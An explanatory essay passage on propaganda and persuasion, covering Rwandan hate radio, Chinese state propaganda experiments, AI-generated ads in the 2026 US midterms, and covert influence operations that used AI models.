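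These cases seem to conflict with the survey experiments in which arguments almost never backfired. One likely explanation is that the experiments tested arguments from sources that people had no strong feelings about, whereas Croats heard broadcasts from a country that had recently occupied their region. In Coppock's terms, the broadcasts carried a strong group cue. The length of exposure may also matter, since people in these cases could listen for months or years. But the studies compare places with and without a signal rather than light and heavy listeners. They show that friendly audiences in Germany and Ukraine were still open to persuasion after long exposure, but not whether later broadcasts had less effect than earlier ones.

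### Hate radio in Rwanda

In 1994, extremists from Rwanda's Hutu majority organised the killing of at least half a million people, mostly from the Tutsi minority. A popular radio station, RTLM, called for the extermination of the Tutsi. *Propaganda and Conflict* (Yanagizawa-Drott, 2014) uses Rwanda's hills to estimate how much the station contributed to the violence. It covers 1,065 villages and measures participation by the number of people later prosecuted. About 77,000 were prosecuted for organised violence, mainly in militias, and about 432,000 for individual attacks.

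On average, about a fifth of a village could receive the radio station RTLM. An increase in coverage of one standard deviation, or roughly 23 percentage points, was associated with 12 to 13 percent more participation in violence. Another station, which didn't call for killing, had no such effect. Yanagizawa-Drott attributes about 51,000 perpetrators, or one in ten of those prosecuted, to RTLM.

Most of the station's effect on militia violence occurred outside the villages that could receive it. Yanagizawa-Drott estimates that RTLM drew 6,000 people into militia violence in places with reception and another 16,000 through neighbouring villages. A few local leaders seem to have acted on the broadcasts and then recruited others in person. These 22,000 people make up 29 percent of those prosecuted for militia violence, whereas the station accounts for only about 7 percent of those who attacked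 outside a militia.

RTLM also told listeners that the government wouldn't punish attacks on Tutsis and would treat Hutus who refused to take part as accomplices of the enemy. Militias and soldiers did kill thousands of Hutus who opposed the genocide, so a listener could hate the message, believe that killing was wrong, and still conclude that it was safer to obey.

Danning's main objection is that reception doesn't measure listening. People in Zambia and Kenya carried radios to the fields and gathered to listen in bars and at neighbours' houses, and there is some evidence that Rwandans did too. Much of Rwanda's farmland is on slopes, where reception is better than in the valleys. People from a village with almost no coverage on the map may therefore have heard RTLM regularly. Danning also notes that 34 percent of households owned a radio, although only about 20 percent of the population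 could receive RTLM. This is weaker evidence, since people could also have used their radios for the government station.

Danning then tested whether the radio coverage data helped predict the violence. Yanagizawa-Drott's model correctly identified which of two randomly chosen villages had more participants 64.4 percent of the time with the radio data and 64.5 percent of the time without it. Danning takes this as a sign that either the measure of listening is flawed or listening didn't increase participation.

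Neither objection shows that the estimate is too high. If people in villages mapped as outside RTLM's range could hear it, their exposure differed less from that of covered villages than the map suggests, which would usually make the measured effect too small. And a cause can explain a tenth of the violence without improving predictions much when villages differ so widely for other reasons. The objections do make the figure of 51,000 less certain than it looks.

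Other research also points to causes besides radio. Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and found that local people had mobilised most of them. He also notes that the most extreme broadcasts came after most of the killing. Hollie Nyseth Brehm reanalysed the coverage data for communes, which are larger than villages, and found no significant link between coverage and the level of killing. However, her earlier study had found that violence began sooner where coverage was better. Straus's main argument is that the broadcasts mattered only within a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* points out that this could be true even if Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate is right. All the villages shared that context, so comparing them can't show what RTLM would have done in peacetime.

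### Propaganda that people dislike and obey

China's main television news programme airs nationwide at 7 p.m. every day, and many viewers ridicule it. The political scientist Haifeng Huang argues that such crude, "hard" propaganda works as a show of strength. In his account, a government must be powerful if it can broadcast unconvincing messages to everyone without anyone openly objecting, and people who notice this are less inclined to challenge it.

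Huang, in *The Pathology of Hard Propaganda*, tested this idea in April 2016 with 598 people from a Chinese website for small paid tasks. A control group saw no propaganda. The others saw one of three real examples: an extravagant poem about the country's leader Xi Jinping, an editorial attacking a businessman who had criticised Xi's demand for loyal media, or a report that 95 percent of overseas viewers were satisfied with a widely mocked New Year gala. Huang then asked what they thought of the country and its government, and whether they would join a protest, using the common code phrase "collective walk". The table shows how each group differed from the control group:

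| Message | Opinion of country and government (scale 5 points wide) | Willingness to protest (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Poem about Xi | −0.31 | −0.07 |
| Editorial attacking a critic | −0.20 | −0.08 |
| Report on the gala | −0.05 | −0.06 |
| All three combined | −0.19 | −0.07 |

People who saw the propaganda thought less of the government and became more interested in moving abroad. When Huang divided people by education, interest in politics, national pride and belief in strong government, no group became more favourable to the government. Russian television had at least persuaded viewers who were already sympathetic, but these messages put off even people who should have been receptive.

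Yet the same people became less willing to protest. The gala report, which had no clear effect on opinion, reduced willingness to protest almost as much as the poem did. Deterrence therefore doesn't seem to depend on making people angry, so reducing their anger wouldn't necessarily make them more willing to protest.

The effects are small, and for the poem and the gala alone the drop in willingness to protest is only borderline significant. Some participants may also have become more careful about what they admitted in a survey, but might still join a real protest. However, those who saw the propaganda were open enough to criticise the government more than the control group did. One more example also affected them even though they had lived with such propaganda for years.

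This is the most troubling historical case for anyone who hopes that backlash will limit persuasion. Experiments usually count a message as a failure if people like its sponsor less afterwards, but a government that mainly wants to deter protest can accept that result. Huang does expect the propaganda to harm the government in the long run, because losing public goodwill leaves it in more danger if its control weakens.

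China came closer to such a moment in late 2022, when protests broke out against its strict "zero-Covid" policy and the government abruptly dropped it. That December, Yang and Zhu (2025), in *Twisted tongue*, showed 3,314 people excerpts from the state news agency and asked whether they would protest against a seven-day local lockdown. Forceful pro-reopening slogans did not clearly deter people from protesting (−0.09 on a seven-point scale). They made people more likely to think the state would see such a protest as rightful (+0.24), presumably because the central government now seemed to agree with the protesters.

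People who read forceful slogans for zero-Covid and then forceful slogans for reopening became less willing to protest (−0.23). Yang and Zhu suggest that a government able to contradict itself so openly looks even stronger. But the difference between −0.09 and −0.23 may be due to chance, so this explanation needs another test.

Contradictory propaganda did more harm when it tried to sound reasonable. People who read expert arguments for zero-Covid and then expert arguments for reopening rated the government's handling of the pandemic 0.16 points lower than the control group did. None of the messages improved that rating, but people who read only the arguments for reopening, in either style, expressed 0.17 to 0.25 points more support for reopening. Many people had probably wanted to reopen already and now felt free to say so.

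### What AI changes

Three conditions explain much of the difference between these cases: whether the audience was already sympathetic, whether it had other sources, and whether people found out about the lies in time. AI affects each differently.

Russian television couldn't avoid the Ukrainians it antagonised, because a transmitter reaches everyone within range, but a chatbot campaign can choose whom to contact. In the example where 60 percent of listeners were friendly, a sponsor that spoke only to them would gain 2.4 points per person in the region instead of 1.2. If 40 percent were friendly, the same approach would turn a small loss into a gain of 1.6 points. People like the Croatian villagers are also less likely to overhear a private conversation, although anyone can publish a screenshot.

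Tailoring the message probably matters less than choosing the audience, since personalisation added so little in the large British experiments. Avoiding opponents can also be a mistake, because the chatbots in those experiments shifted opponents' views the most. Hostile audiences in Ukraine either didn't move or moved away from the message, most likely because they were hearing from an enemy and the British participants weren't. A sponsor with a bad reputation can therefore avoid backlash by staying away from people who dislike it or by hiding who it is.

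The second method already works for human propagandists. *How Propaganda Moderates the Influence of Opinion Leaders on Social Media* (Huang, Wang and Shao, 2018) surveyed 1,326 internet users in Beijing and found that online opinion leaders swayed people's views on policy when people didn't see them as part of the propaganda campaign. Wellington House had relied on the same effect a century earlier, when it recruited famous novelists. With AI, propagandists can create any number of apparently independent voices without recruiting such people.

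Rival sources are harder for a sponsor to overcome. *Media and Political Persuasion* studied the independent television channel NTV during Russia's 1999 parliamentary election. NTV reduced the vote for the government's party, but it had less effect on people who knew more about politics or got political news elsewhere. In a country with many news outlets and competing chatbots, one slanted chatbot should have less influence than a broadcaster without rivals. This protection disappears if a government controls all the chatbots people can use, as the Nazis controlled German radio.

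Lies have historically been exposed too late to protect the people who believed them. Researchers can now check a chatbot's claims within days, and some platforms keep records of what accounts have posted. But millions of private conversations leave much less of a public record than newspapers do. Ponsonby could look up what the British press had printed in 1917, while someone investigating a chatbot campaign ten years later might find that nobody had kept the conversations.

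AI may also let governments replace some of their crude propaganda. Huang suggests that such propaganda persists partly because lower-level officials find it easier to produce than anything subtle. *How Soft Propaganda Persuades* reports that authoritarian governments already spend a growing share of their propaganda budgets on other forms. A language model can turn a stiff slogan into a friendly explanation at almost no cost, which removes the clumsiness that alienated Huang's participants.

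Filling every television screen at 7 p.m. is an impressive show of strength because only a government could do it. A flood of AI-written posts would be less useful for this purpose, since anyone can produce one. The AI equivalent of the broadcast would be to make every assistant in the country, whichever company built it, praise the leader. Users might find this ridiculous and still draw the conclusion Huang describes.

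A campaign can also do harm when few people engage with it. Few people answer a political chatbot, and each voter it persuades normally adds just one vote. In Rwanda, however, people who acted on radio propaganda recruited others who hadn't heard it. A campaign to get people to organise, intimidate or attack can therefore succeed with far fewer listeners than a campaign to win an election, as long as it reaches people whom others will follow.

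## The 2026 US midterms and online influence operations

In the November 2026 midterms, American campaigns made the largest open use of AI in electioneering so far. Candidates and political groups spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads, about 90% of it on the Republican side, and Republicans then lost heavily. The ads were such a small part of the campaign that the results would look much the same whether they had helped a little, hurt a little or done nothing, so the losses do not show that voters turned against the ads.

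### What the money bought

The spending figures come from a group of political scientists who track election advertising. The Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026) explains how they find AI ads. They look for disclaimers, follow news reports and watch for AI visuals, then use a commercial firm's estimate of what each ad cost to run. Their count grew quickly:

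| Date of count | AI ads found | Spending | Republican share of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million | – |
| 4 September | 164 | Just under $80 million | 83% |
| 15 October | 220 | Over $137 million | 88% |
| 29 October | – | At least $187 million | About 90% |

In 2024 the group had found less than $50,000 of such spending. Deck (2026), in *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*, applies the 90 percent figure to the number of ads, while Tadepalli applies it to the money. The October count found 81 percent of the ads and 88 percent of the spending, which makes Tadepalli's version more likely.

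These totals are too low, since many uses of AI leave no visible sign and no federal rule requires campaigns to disclose them. Greenwood (2026), in *Political Advertisers Have Spent At Least $137 Million on AI-Generated Ads*, reports that only 27 percent of the 220 ads carried an AI disclaimer. The true share is probably lower, because the researchers found some of the ads by searching for disclaimers.

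*How the 2026 Midterms Became a $12 Billion Cycle* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that political advertisers spent more than $12 billion in the 2026 cycle. The $187 million spent on AI ads was only about 1.6 percent of that total. On the Republican side, AI ads made up roughly 3 percent of the $5.51 billion spent.

An AI-generated ad is also very different from the chatbots that outperformed champion debaters. It may use AI only for a stock shot of a handshake. Chatbots seem to persuade by making many factual claims and answering objections, which a short video can't do. AI makes a video cheaper to produce, but the campaign still has to pay for airtime.

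### Deepfakes in Texas

The most prominent AI ads came from the Texas Senate race between Republican Ken Paxton and Democrat James Talarico. *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes one of Paxton's ads, in which an AI-generated Talarico writes in a Bible with a crayon and gives an invented speech about God and gender.

Talarico's campaign tried to turn the ads against Paxton. *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire* (Shuham, 2026) describes a reply in which he walks among television sets playing the attacks, denies them and says that "the truth about Ken Paxton is bad enough". Another Talarico ad, about data centres, carried the notice "Made by humans, not AI". Talarico won, although he was one of the most deepfaked candidates of the year.

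This is weak evidence of backlash, because nobody knows how Talarico would have done without the deepfakes. Campaigns also have the most reason to attack opponents who might beat them, so heavily deepfaked candidates should win fairly often even if the deepfakes do them some harm.

Voters say they dislike such ads. Shuham reports that in the AAPC Foundation's survey, around nine in ten likely voters rejected faked videos of opponents, even if the videos disclosed the use of AI. About 84 percent objected to a campaign using AI to imitate its own candidate's voice. But people can disapprove of a method without changing their vote. Similarly, participants in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's experiment disapproved of a campaign's chatbot but were no less interested in talking to it.

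Two older experiments measured reactions more directly. In 2021 Tom Dobber and colleagues showed some of their 278 Dutch participants a deepfake in which a Christian Democratic politician seemed to joke about the crucifixion. Those who saw it thought less of the politician but, on average, not of the party. A fake like the Bible ad can therefore hurt its target, at least when nobody exposes it. In 2024 researchers at New York University found that AI disclaimers on political ads made viewers think less of the candidate who ran the ad. If that finding holds, campaigns have a good reason to leave disclaimers out where the law allows.

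Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan project, told Rogelberg that voters may be influenced by false claims in an ad even when they recognise it as AI. Ridout thinks Republicans used more AI partly because their voters are more likely to respond to it neutrally or favourably. If he is right, the campaigns that expected the least backlash ran most of the ads, so their experience can't show how voters in general would react.

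In *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, Javaid (2026) reports for NPR that Republican strategists said after the election that campaigns were still learning how to use AI in ads and had much left to try. Tadepalli, citing interviews by Poynter, says campaigns acknowledged that the ads hadn't been very effective. Campaign workers know a good deal about what they tried, but without a comparison group they can't know what difference it made. Consultants who hope to sell AI ads in 2028 also have an interest in blaming inexperience rather than the ads.

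### The case that AI persuasion left no trace

Tadepalli uses the election to test whether AI persuades people outside experiments. Every campaign could use AI that had beaten skilled humans at changing minds. If it also worked in campaigns, voters should have swung late toward the side that used it, and polls would have missed part of that swing. Republicans ran most of the AI ads, so they should have done better than their polls. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

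Tadepalli's main explanation is that campaigns, unlike researchers, have to reach people who haven't agreed to listen, as the low reply rates to AI texts show.

Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, reaches a similar view. Linch guesses that AI is, overall, more persuasive than an ordinary person but less persuasive than an ordinary professional, and gives more weight to its apparently small effect on the world than to the experiments. But Linch's definition of persuasion includes getting attention and building relationships. An AI that wins every argument but can't get anyone to listen would score badly on this definition and very well in the experiments, so the two kinds of evidence conflict less than they seem.

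### How small an effect could hide

The poll argument works only if AI ads could have had an effect large enough to see. Suppose, generously, that all Republican advertising together raised the party's vote by two percentage points, and that a dollar spent on AI ads did as much as any other dollar. With 3 percent of the money, AI ads would have contributed:

0.03 × 2 = 0.06 percentage points

This would be about 2,400 votes in a state with four million voters, enough to decide a very close race but far too few to detect when the polling error is four points. AI ads would have had to be about sixteen times as effective per dollar as the party's other ads to produce a swing of even one point. The election is therefore evidence against AI ads having very large effects, but not against modest ones.

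Polls would also have picked up much of any effect before election day. Someone won over by an ad in September would have told an October pollster that they were voting Republican. Only persuasion after the final polls, or among people pollsters don't reach, could make a party beat its polls. About $137 million of the AI spending had already been counted by mid-October.

Polls can miss for many other reasons, such as which people answer them and how pollsters predict turnout, so the four-point error is no better as evidence that AI ads backfired. Donald Trump's declining popularity also probably hurt Republicans more than their AI ads did. As his approval rating fell, the share of Republican broadcast ads in which he appeared dropped from 48 percent during the primaries to 2 percent in the general election.

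Comparing the parties is misleading too, because Democrats also used AI, but less visibly. Around 200 campaigns used CampSight, a progressive group's tool that tracks what chatbots tell voters about candidates and suggests ways to improve the answers, such as putting full policy proposals on a campaign's website. If this changed any votes, it would have weakened the pattern Tadepalli was looking for. Jordan Haines, the group's chief technology officer, told Shuham that chatbots' answers were also influencing the positions candidates took.

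Spending more on ads does not buy proportionally more exposure. In Senate races in the two weeks to 11 October, Republicans spent 36 percent more than Democrats but aired only about 20 percent more broadcast ads, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *GOP Lead in Senate Spending Narrows* (2026). Republicans relied more on outside groups, which pay more per ad.

Comparing ad spending with results across states can mislead, because parties move money in response to the race. The Wesleyan Media Project's *Ad Spending Up Sharply in Senate Races* (2026) reports that 93 percent of late-October ad spending in Georgia favoured the Democrat, because pro-Republican spending there had dropped sharply. Someone making the comparison might credit the ads for a win that the parties already expected.

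### Ordinary ads do little too

If AI ads did fail to change votes, they failed at something political advertising rarely does. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on campaign contact and advertising, and found an average effect of zero on vote choice in general elections. Contact long before election day did persuade voters when the effect was measured immediately, but the effect faded. Campaigns also persuaded voters when a candidate held unusually unpopular views and the campaign worked unusually hard to find persuadable voters.

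Later research found small effects rather than none. In 2020 Coppock and two colleagues reported testing 49 ads from the 2016 presidential campaign on 34,000 people. On average, an ad moved opinions of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale and vote choice by 0.7 percentage points. In 2022 John Sides, Lynn Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw published a comparison of neighbouring counties that received different television ads during elections from 2000 to 2018. They found that advertising changes votes, and has a much larger effect in races for lower offices than in presidential elections.

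If human-made ads usually have little measurable effect on an election, the lack of a measurable effect from AI ads in the midterms can't show that AI is less persuasive than people. It also isn't evidence of reactance, since nobody attributes the small effects of ordinary ads to voters resenting persuasion by humans. Many viewers have already made up their minds, forget the ad, or soon see one from the other side.

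A campaign could learn more by making an ad with and without AI and randomly choosing which households see each version on streaming services. To reliably detect a difference of 0.7 percentage points in the vote, researchers would have to survey about 80,000 voters in each group. They could detect anger at the sponsor or a drop in donations with far fewer people if those reactions were stronger than the effect on the vote.

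### Covert operations and the Breakout Scale

Campaigns that air ads openly can buy an audience. People who run covert influence operations, with fake accounts and invented news sites, usually have to attract one. Investigators often grade their success with the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo published in 2020 and later used at OpenAI. It has six categories:

| Category | How far the operation has spread |
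|---|---|
| 1 | One community on one platform |
| 2 | Several communities on one platform, or several platforms without spreading further on any of them |
| 3 | Several communities on several platforms |
| 4 | Mainstream media outside social media |
| 5 | Celebrities or other prominent people repeat its claims |
| 6 | It triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or calls for violence |

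In May 2024 OpenAI published its first report on covert operations that had used its models. It described five, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. According to Tadepalli, none scored above 2. Many operators had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. The posts got little attention, and people who never see a post can't get angry about it or learn to distrust it.

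But five failures are a small sample. Even if OpenAI had picked them at random from all operations, zero successes would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 45 percent. The operators also had much weaker models than those available in 2026, though better writing alone wouldn't have attracted readers.

OpenAI could only report operations that it had detected, so the ones it reported aren't a random sample. It can watch accounts that use its own service, but not someone running an open model on their own computer. Careless operators are easier to catch and probably less persuasive. Suppose ten operations in a hundred gain a real audience. If investigators catch half of the failures but only one of the successes, they will report 45 failures and one success, which is a success rate of about 2 percent instead of 10. The bias can also run the other way, since a popular fake account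 attracts more scrutiny than one with no followers.

At least one operation that used AI reached a large audience. DC Weekly was the Russian propaganda site whose AI-assisted articles readers found as persuasive as its earlier ones. In late 2023 it helped spread a false story that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought two yachts with American aid, and the BBC reported that members of Congress repeated it. That would put the operation in category 5 at least. The operation used AI mostly to fill the site with rewritten news so that it looked like a real newspaper. The story spread widely because politicians with large followings passed it on.

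Such people don't need AI to spread a claim. PolitiFact, an American fact-checking organisation, makes this point about the 2024 election, when Trump repeatedly said in speeches and interviews that illegal immigrants were being brought into the country to vote. By October more than half of Americans said they were concerned about noncitizens voting. The polling can't show how many of them were worried because of Trump, but no network of fake accounts could have given the claim as much exposure.

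The scale also measures reach rather than persuasion. The Zurich researchers ran their experiment in one Reddit forum, so it belonged in category 1 before anyone exposed it. Yet by their own count, about one in six of their personalised and generic comments changed the mind of the person they answered. A chatbot that persuaded thousands of people in private conversations wouldn't fit on the scale, because nothing would spread from one person to another.

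### Fake accounts on chip exports

Influence operations may not need to persuade the public. Tadepalli cites an investigation by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, that found hundreds of fake accounts opposing American limits on chip exports and arguing that the chipmaker Nvidia should be free to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that an unknown account posting a stock phrase has ever changed anyone's mind about chip exports.

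That is a reasonable guess about ordinary readers, few of whom have a view on chip exports. But the accounts might still have some influence if a congressional aide or a journalist mistook them for real public opposition. A small number of officials set export rules, so an operation could affect policy without moving the public. Measuring this would require knowing what those officials saw and whether they believed it, and neither a reach score nor an opinion poll measures that.

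### Attention, credibility or reactance

Attention is the only limit these cases identify with much confidence, and only for text-message chatbots and the fake accounts in OpenAI's report. Hardly anyone replied to either. Attention is a less complete explanation for the AI ads, because campaigns paid to put them in front of people. Those ads may have had small effects for the same reasons other ads do.

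Doubts about credibility may have limited the effect of some AI ads. Talarico's replies gave Texans a reason to doubt what they had seen, and Ridout worries that voters who see many fakes will decide to believe nothing. But most AI ads carried no disclaimer, and viewers who didn't realise that an ad used AI couldn't have discounted it for that reason. Neither the election results nor the polls about acceptable uses of AI measure reactance.

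Javaid (2026) reports in *Postmortem of AI ads* that data AI companies gathered during the midterms will help them target future ads to very specific audiences. Better targeting would help campaigns if the main problem in 2026 was that ads reached too many people who didn't care or had already decided. It would also make fakes harder to rebut, since Talarico could rebut the Bible ad on television only because it was widely known.
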